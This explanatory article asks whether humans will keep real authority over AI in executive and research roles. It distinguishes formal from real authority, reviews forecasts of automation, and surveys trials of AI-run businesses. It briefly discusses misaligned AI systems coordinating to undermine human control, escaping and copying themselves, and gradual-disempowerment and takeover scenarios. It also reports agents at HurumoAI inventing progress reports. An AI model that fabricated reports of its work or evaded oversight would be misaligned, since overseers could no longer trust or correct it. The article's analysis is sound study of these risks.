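# Will humans keep authority over AI in key roles, and is the dispute about capability or choice?

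## What it means to hold authority in a role

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software, search the scientific literature and recommend decisions to managers. Some forecasters expect them to eventually run companies, direct research and develop new AI with no person making the decisions. Others expect people to stay in charge, either because the systems will not be good enough or because people will choose not to hand over the work. But "in charge" can mean several things, and a conversation that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025 shows how easily people confuse them.

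In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser on advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, whether an AI that could start and run a successful company would worry him. He doubted that the question made sense, because a company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and a system that every rival can also use gives no edge. Cotra accepted this but concluded that if every company uses AI, a person who runs one without AI advice cannot compete. Even with the advice, that person might have to leave high-level strategy to the AI as well. She asked whether things were heading toward people being "CEOs on paper" who must let their AI make all the decisions because every other company is doing the same.

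Narayanan replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world," but he was not sure that it was a safety risk. He compared AI to the internet, which no company could now do without. He expected the change to take decades, with the job of running a company shifting at each step towards whatever AI could not yet do. Cotra thought the transition might take only a few years and happen largely inside AI companies, leaving governments little time to respond.

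Cotra and Narayanan appear to agree about chief executives and disagree about the timetable, but it is less clear what Narayanan was agreeing to. Cotra had described a mild condition, in which executives who ignore AI advice lose to those who take it, and a much stronger one, in which executives decide nothing. The internet comparison fits the mild condition far better, since nobody lets the internet set a company's strategy. Narayanan's other writing also suggests he meant the mild condition. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), his essay with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, predicts that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. That prediction is hard to reconcile with chief executives who are in charge in name only, unless a person can hand over nearly all the decisions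 and still be in control in some meaningful sense.

Readers of the exchange have interpreted this same point differently. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took Narayanan to mean systems to which Tim Cook could leave most of the decisions in running Apple. The post's author thought such systems would have to be close to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A commenter replied that a chief executive might instead defer to many narrow tools, each competent at one part of the job. The author later remarked that people imagine completely different things from the same description of a future AI system.

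### The right to decide, and who actually decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, which a law, a contract or an organisation's rules may confer. A corporation's shareholders have it over a merger and over the election of directors. Real authority is effective control over a decision, whoever holds the formal right. When top executives routinely approve whatever projects a division proposes, the head of that division has real authority over those projects but no formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority tends to go to whoever is better informed. They had human bosses and subordinates in mind, but the two definitions apply just as well when the subordinate is software.

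Deference usually connects the two when AI is involved. It means accepting an AI system's recommendation without judging it independently. A purchasing manager who signs with whichever supplier the software ranks first is deferring, even though she is free to pick another. Doing this once is harmless and often sensible. If she does it every time, the software has real authority over the choice of suppliers, although she still signs the contracts.

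Cotra treated deference as something that outsiders could measure, given enough access. She asked Narayanan to suppose that we could see inside the AI companies and found them rapidly giving AI systems deference in broad areas, up to the level of a team leader, including procurement and moving significant sums of money. He answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Their agreement is useful because they expect very different things, and the evidence they agree on concerns what AI systems do inside a firm rather than job titles.

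People can defer to a machine for reasons other than laziness or awe. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even where the system has no human-like understanding of its role. For example, a firm might require staff to justify in writing any decision that departs from a credit score, but not one that follows it. Staff would keep the right to disagree but use it less.

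Revoking an AI system's authority means taking back authority that it was given or has acquired. This goes further than overruling the system, as when a manager takes it off the job instead of just rejecting one recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, unless the company has given the subordinate an irrevocable contractual right to make it. Authority can also be revoked from outside the firm, as when regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a robotaxi company. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is a large part of why Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo, and they credit the standing threat of revocation with restraining the other companies in the industry. This was a fairly easy case, because the regulators' right to act was clear and the cities where Cruise operated had not come to depend on its cars.

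In Cotra's scenario, chief executives keep their title and formal authority but no longer make the decisions in practice. They could legally overrule the AI, but they don't because they would lose business.

A power to overrule may mean little if its holder can't realistically use it. Researchers who write about "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, have tried to set a standard for when human authority is real. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that human choices must actually shape the outcome. For example, a physician who disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. This standard rules out systems whose design blocks human corrections, but it does much less about an executive who has authority on paper and never makes corrections, even though they would take effect.

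### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Oversight is any arrangement by which people check, limit or correct an AI system. For example, an inspector might reject faulty goods at the end of an automated production line. According to Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, managers can describe the inspector as one component of the production system, a "human in the loop", or as a separate check on a system that has already done its work. Manheim and Homewood use narrower terms than most regulators do. They keep "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for reviewing the system afterwards and setting policy. They base part of their case on research by Cullen and Brennan, which found that a company's board cannot control, monitor and oversee it all at once.

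The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action before the system takes it. Few people who have studied this arrangement trust it as a general solution. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an extreme form of oversight. They argue that in most settings it loses much of the benefit of automation, so either the human starts approving actions without properly reviewing them or a less careful competitor wins. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to tick a box in a process that was never designed to respect their judgement. Such people have only formal authority over the system's actions. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can exercise effective control, provided that the designers set out to achieve this and can show that they have.

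A looser arrangement is for a person to monitor the system as it works and step in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, offers some evidence of how people behave when they can choose between this and step-by-step approval. It covers users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users were also more willing to let the agent act without approving its individual steps. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

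Anthropic suggests that people stop checking each action and start supervising the work as a whole, which would explain both trends. That seems plausible, but the company has an interest in the reassuring interpretation, and the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. Monitoring is also easier to learn in programming, because bad code often fails within minutes, while the flaws in a corporate strategy may take years to appear.

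To monitor a system, a person has to understand it well enough to recognise a failure and have time to act. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers must fix the permitted limits in advance. They also note that spotting a problem prevents nothing unless someone can also control the system.

The loosest arrangement is auditing, where people review a record of the system's decisions, perhaps once a quarter. Audits can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single decision, and can lead a firm to correct or withdraw the system. They depend on auditors being able to recognise errors, which Manheim and Homewood do not assume. Audits also happen after decisions have taken effect. This hardly matters for small expense claims, because the firm can recover the money, but it matters more if an AI system buys another company, because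 the purchase would be complete before the audit.

Under any of the three arrangements, a board could honestly report that humans oversee its AI, but the amount of real authority those humans have would be very different in each.

### Capability and authorisation

Two more terms are needed to describe how an AI system might come to hold a role in the first place. Capability is whether the system can do the work of the role reliably enough and at an acceptable cost. Authorisation is a decision by people or institutions to let it decide or act in the role. The chance that people openly give an AI system a role by some date, T, is then the product of two probabilities:

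P(AI openly given the role by T) = P(capable by T) × P(authorised by T, given capable by T)

The second factor is the probability that people will authorise the system, given that it can do the job. The equation covers only appointments of systems that can do the job, so it excludes a firm naming a chatbot as its chief executive for publicity.

Separating capability from choice is useful because the same forecast can rest on opposite beliefs. Two forecasters might each give a 20% chance that some large company will have an AI chief executive by a given date. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that a capable system will exist, and a 25% chance that a company will appoint it if it does. The second puts those chances at 25% and 80%. If a system then appeared that could plainly do the job, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 25% and the second's to 80%.

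In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy, meaning how far its designers let it operate without its user, is a design decision that developers can make separately from what the agent is able to do. They illustrate this with an agent that has the same underlying model, tools and computer at each of five levels of autonomy, and is asked each time for help in understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level the user is an "operator", who plans the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports. At the third the user is a "consultant", and the agent plans and does the work, asking for preferences and feedback along the way. At the fourth, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the scale, the user is an "approver", whose permission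 the agent needs only in specified risky situations. At the fifth the user is an "observer", who can only monitor.

Authorisation comes in degrees, as the scale suggests. Liu and Xu would tie the degree to the risk, with full autonomy for AI in routine tasks such as data entry, compulsory human supervision for tasks of moderate risk, and a purely supporting role where lives are at stake. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", in which its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in use. Anthropic is judging its own product, but its claim is that AI is currently held back more by limited authorisation than by limited capability.

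The factors affect each other, which the equation permits. Narayanan argued to Cotra that AI systems will often have to learn a job by doing real tasks inside organisations. If he is right, companies that refuse to authorise AI systems in small ways will also delay gains in those systems' capability. Competition between firms, if it works as Cotra fears, would push up the second factor. The definition of capability also involves a choice, because somebody has to decide how many errors a system can make and still work "reliably enough".

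Two cases fall outside the equation. In one, real authority passes to AI without anyone authorising it. Cotra's chief executives are an example, since no board in her scenario ever votes to put an AI in charge. Much of what Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors have called gradual disempowerment also fits. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes their paper because it contrasts with more familiar scenarios, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people and seize control fairly suddenly. This case may not require a system that could do the whole job. If the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum is right, a chief executive could defer to a dozen narrow tools until she had little left to decide, while no single AI could yet replace her and the first factor in the equation was still close to zero.

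In the other case an AI system takes authority against its instructions. Cotra told Narayanan that if AI systems were systematically misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and were collectively very powerful, they might coordinate to undermine human control, in which case people could not count on some AIs to keep the others in check. Narayanan thought safety should not depend on such behaviour being difficult. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and would build up defences against weak models before strong ones arrive. Nobody authorises the system in this case, so it has to be able to get around the people who would stop it, whether or not it could run a company well.

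## Forecasts of AI in charge, and what they measure

Forecasters' dates for AI taking over important jobs range from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of that range comes from disagreement, but much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions. Most have estimated capability, a few have estimated authorisation, and hardly any have estimated real authority, which is what Cotra and Narayanan were discussing.

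### A company openly run by an AI

The forecast that comes closest to measuring authorisation alone is from Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts from volunteers. *When will the first company with a market cap above the given...*, a question by the user will_aldred (2024), asks when an AI will first "openly" hold the job of chief executive. In September 2025 the combined forecast was August 2050 for a company worth more than $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth more than $1 trillion.

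A month earlier, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was July 2032, about 18 years before the forecast date for an AI chief executive at a billion-dollar company. This gap does not necessarily mean that boards would be reluctant to appoint systems that could do the job.

The numbers are too weak to support that reading. Only 18 people had answered the question about chief executives, and the answers have been very uncertain. An undated Metaculus summary of the question, which doesn't specify a company size, gives a median of July 2057, with a quarter of the probability before May 2034 and 21.2% after 2100. The 18-year gap between the two medians is small compared with that spread.

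The definitions differ as well. Metaculus counts a system as general AI once it passes a set of tests, including assembling a model car. A system might pass them all and still make a poor chief executive, so forecasters may be allowing some of the 18 years for further gains in capability. The word "openly" also makes the forecast date later, because Cotra's "CEOs on paper" would not count. A forecaster who expected that arrangement at every large company by 2035 could still answer 2065, or never.

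Even if the definitions matched, the gap between two medians isn't a waiting time. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that some company appoints an AI two years after a capable system appears, and a 40% chance that no company ever does. Her chance of an appointment by year T is then:

P(appointed by T) = 0.6 × P(capable by T − 2)

The forecaster's probability of an AI chief executive reaches 50% only after her probability that AI can do the job reaches about 83%. If she puts the probability of capability at 50% by 2032 and 83% by 2048, her median date for an AI chief executive is 2050. That is 18 years after her median date for capability, though she doesn't expect any company to wait that long to appoint a capable AI.

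The two company sizes make a slightly better comparison, because the definition is the same for both. The forecasters expected a trillion-dollar company to put an AI in charge about 15 years after a billion-dollar one did. Greater caution at the largest companies would explain the gap, but so would their small number. Thousands of companies are worth a billion dollars and only a handful are worth a trillion, so the first to put an AI in charge would probably be a billion-dollar company even if the largest were no more cautious.

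Metaculus forecasters also seemed to doubt that company leaders would choose to hold AI back, at least in public. In September 2025, 33 of them gave a 15% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI before 2027, according to the same page as will_aldred's question.

### What researchers think machines could do

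Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which the project published in September 2026 but conducted in December 2024.

These researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098. A reader could easily take this gap as the time society would need to accept capable machines.

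If respondents followed their instructions, the gap between their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and for full automation of labour cannot measure human choice, because both questions asked only about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and her co-authors told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Their question about full automation of labour asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do each of them better and more cheaply than people, and it carried the same instruction about feasibility.

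Logically, there should be no gap between the dates, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. According to the survey paper, it is unclear why the dates are so far apart. Portfolio adds that differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of the gap. Perhaps people picture a surgeon's whole working life when they read "occupation", but something a machine already does when they read "task".

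AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions have stayed nearly identical from round to round, so readers can follow the gap over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that the gap already existed in the first round, when researchers put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey taken in | Researchers | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
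|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap shrank by 48 years between 2022 and 2024. If it measured reluctance, researchers would have cut their estimate of how long people will resist capable machines by that much in about two years, which is hard to believe. And if phrasing can produce such a large gap between two answers, the 18 years on Metaculus look even less informative.

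Specialists have also mistaken the question about occupations for a forecast of adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". The questionnaire doesn't support that reading, which would mean that researchers in 2023 expected a 69-year delay between machines that could do everything and an economy that used them. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction not to consider adoption. If so, the 2098 date includes some expected reluctance, but nobody can now tell how much.

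The dates may be unreliable even as forecasts of capability. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the surveyed venues. Those researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have the most reason to expect their own work to succeed.

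### Automated coders and researchers

Forecasts about AI research itself tend to give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by a choice that an AI company would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the "Superhuman AI Researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

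These definitions describe what AI can do, even though they may sound like forecasts of mass dismissals. The imagined company has to give up either its people or its AI, whereas a real company can keep both. Suppose a laboratory could make 10 units of progress a year with AI alone, 9 with the best people alone and 14 with both. It would have reached the milestone and would still have a good reason to employ researchers, though the definition doesn't specify whether they would decide anything.

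On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their forecast leaves out one of the main choices people could make. Someone who expected governments to impose a long pause could accept the rest of their reasoning and still expect a much later date.

The group changed its forecast because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Before this, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

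The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, partly because of its method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The forecasters had relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. But they acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. By August 2026 they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend to the level they think an Automated Coder would provide.

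Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the basis of such forecasts. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, whose acceleration led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast, so the two sides are partly looking at different companies.

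People inside the AI companies have offered dates too. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Read literally, Clark's forecast requires that people take no part in the work, as well as that they aren't needed, so his figures combine whether AI will be able to do it alone with whether people will let it. OpenAI could meet its target while people still chose every research question.

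*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, claims that the leading companies expect a complete handover to AI agents between 2027 and 2028. A handover is complete only when the agents have both the capability and the authority to do the research, review it and make the decisions, with no person directing or authorising anything. But the paper also reports that decision-making has been handed over least. People still set the higher-level direction, and senior staff still make the final decision on whether to release a model. A company's target for a capable system doesn't show that these people plan to give up their decisions by 2028.

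People outside the companies mostly expect later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026, months before the AI Futures Project's November update. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, expected it in 2047. The definition covers much more than AI research, so a date of 2050 doesn't directly contradict a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But most people who expect such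 a researcher in 2027 would also expect it to bring the other abilities much sooner.

Many forecasters doubt that AI progress will speed up sharply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, in two years. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

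Interviews with AI researchers show a similar split. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most of the researchers expected AI agents to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous AI developers. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

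Researchers disagree about whether AI can already repeatedly improve itself with little human intervention. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought such AI already existed, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away. The sample is small, but such wide disagreement about current systems suggests that respondents interpreted the description differently.

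### Decisions without people

Surveys of business leaders come closer to measuring authorisation in ordinary companies. IBM's *Only 25% of workers are using AI* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 chief executives, who expect AI to make 48% of operational decisions without human intervention by 2030, compared with 25% today. Chief executives would authorise this change, so their expectations are some evidence of what will happen. But IBM sells systems that do this work, and it advertises its AI agents beneath the article.

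The percentages are also hard to interpret because they depend on what counts as one decision. A retailer whose software sets 100,000 prices every night has automated nearly all its operational decisions by number, even if people choose every supplier and shop manager. The chief executives expected AI to make decisions particularly where firms can write down rules and limits, which suggests that many had routine decisions like these in mind. A rise from 25% to 48% might therefore not change who makes a company's most important decisions.

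In the same survey, 83% of chief executives believed that success with AI depends more on people's adoption of it than on the technology. Adoption here mostly means employees using the tools, which only a quarter of them do regularly. The finding therefore gives little support to the view that choice is the main constraint, because an employee who avoids a chatbot is making a very different choice from a board that refuses to appoint an AI.

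Other surveys cover what might go wrong if people lose authority. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One risk, loss of human agency, includes people delegating key decisions to AI. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%, but loss of human agency was not among them, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

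The experts behind that figure were estimating harm, not the chance that people will lose authority. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy around the world. If AI made most company decisions and made them well, the experts might count no harm. A related risk, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, came eighth when experts picked the risks that concerned them most, but only 20th when they rated severity.

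The AI Impacts survey has a similar limitation because it asks about extinction and disempowerment together. Someone who worried only about extinction could give the same answer as someone who worried only about losing control. Researchers in the 2024 round gave an average chance of 18.3% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio.

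The most detailed predictions about real authority are in scenarios. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland describes an ending to *AI 2027* in which AI systems run practically everything by 2030. People may still be "technically supposed to approve things", but they have little power, because the systems are so capable and any country that didn't put them in charge would lose to one that did. Lifland and his co-authors considered this ending more likely than the alternative, in which the leading company slows down. They did not expect events to follow the story closely, and Lifland accepts that many of its details are individually unlikely.

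Some recent warnings are more urgent. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible but unlikely that humanity will effectively lose control of its future in 2027. Neither gives a date for the less dramatic possibility Cotra describes, in which chief executives stay in office but leave the decisions to AI.

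## Chief executives: what AI has been shown to do

Nobody has yet shown an AI system running a large company. The evidence about AI chief executives comes from simulated businesses, a few small real ones, and organisations that gave an AI the title. A chief executive gathers information, chooses a strategy, allocates money and people, persuades others, and answers for the results. An AI system could be good at some of these tasks and poor at others, and most trials test only one or two.

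### Gathering information and choosing a strategy

Between February and July 2024, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School set GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, against 344 people in a computer game. Each player ran a company in a simplified model of the American car industry. The human players were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank, according to the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted. They had to make the company as valuable as possible without a virtual board firing them, Entrepreneur reports.

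GPT-4o beat the human players on profitability and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Mudassir, one of the researchers, said this was why it "did not do well on survival". The article's title, "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs", overstates the result, since the human players were students and bankers. The game's designers had also decided in advance what counted as success, whereas real chief executives often have to work that out for themselves.

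Researchers at Princeton University have since built a harder test called CEO-Bench, described in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. An AI agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. The agent's score is the cash left at the end, and the company goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero.

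In the test, the agent has to gather information for itself. It can search a database of 19 tables, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer this from cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. Costs are immediate, but the benefits of spending may take weeks to appear.

Most of the models went broke, and only three finished with more money than they started with. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all of them. This is a poor result for the models, but it also suggests that success in the simulation may depend more on steadiness than on strategic insight. If so, a model that topped the rankings might still be a mediocre strategist.

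The two tests set different standards. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat people on a test where it only had to do better than the other players, while most of the models on CEO-Bench could not keep a company solvent. GPT-4o also did badly when survival was the measure.

Chief executives also depend on what their subordinates tell them. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents. Ratliff shared the top job with an agent called Kyle. The agent serving as chief technology officer once gave him a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, though no development work had been done. Such inventions then stayed in the agents' memory as facts. Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was made up, and he had to work out which parts. HurumoAI's app has some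 users, but the company has made no money.

### Allocating money and people

Most of the evidence on allocating money and people comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent has to manage stock and prices while dealing with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, though this figure doesn't come from people playing the game. Epoch AI notes that even the top models make only a small fraction of that amount.

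Real customers have caused other problems. In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco, according to IntuitionLabs. A trial at the offices of the Wall Street Journal added a second agent to act as the shopkeeper's chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The newspaper's reporters also talked the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the AI chief executive did not prevent this.

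The most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna chose the merchandise, advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. It rejected computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive.

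Human attendants still greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). An Andon Labs employee was Luna's main human contact. Software checked Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerted the lab when Luna broke a rule, so that its staff could step in.

The shop has lost money, with its bank balance falling from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. It is hard to tell how much of this was Luna's fault. Andon Labs had agreed to the rent, which came to $37,500 over five months and would explain nearly all of the $38,814 fall if the shop paid it. Many new shops run by people also lose money at first, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

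Luna's management of staff provides clearer evidence. Luna wrote the attendance policy itself after the shop opened, as Stan (2026) stresses in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, but then lost track of it. Meanwhile, one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

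The problem continued in July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas corrected what they could and put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

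Running an online business doesn't require knowledge of equipment such as ovens, but an agent can still struggle with it. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that ran a simple iPhone app for 24 hours, with its own computer, bank account and payment card. It made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Users rose from 61 to 66, revenue was zero, and the balance fell from $350 to $250.50. A day is too short to judge a business, but the lab was not impressed enough to let the agent continue.

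Limited capability held these agents back more than limited authority did. Andon Labs let Luna make almost every decision about the shop, but Luna forgot its own rules, and more authority would not have fixed that. According to RetailOwner, Axel Backlund, the lab's other founder, told reporters that Luna could do each task individually but that "maybe there's something more strategic" missing. If he is right, tests of separate tasks will overestimate how close AI is to running a company.

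### Persuading others and answering for results

The trials contain less evidence about persuasion. Luna persuaded people to work for it, and Andon Labs' café agent did the same by telephone. Neither had to win over investors, a regulator or a workforce facing redundancies. In the Wall Street Journal trial, the problem was that customers persuaded the AI. A chief executive negotiating for a company also has to resist bad offers.

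Answering for results is harder to test because an AI agent has no salary or career to lose. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, although Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes his businesses as having no human "decision-makers". In its launch announcement, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend "on an AI's judgment alone", but added, "For now." Its staff therefore had the formal authority to dismiss the late employee, and also decided when Luna should consider the matter.

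Some companies have given an AI an executive title. In August 2022, NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named a virtual character called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Dictador, a rum producer, made a humanoid robot called Mika its chief executive in the same year. Both relied on technology much weaker than the models that later went bankrupt on CEO-Bench, so it is very unlikely that either AI was making its company's important decisions. The appointments are better evidence that the companies wanted publicity than that they gave an AI authority.

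Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further in October 2025 by appointing an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article on the website of the business school INSEAD. The vote gives SKAI formal power, which Tang Yu and Mika may never have had. SKAI's real authority depends on how often its vote changes a decision and whether the human directors defer to it before they vote.

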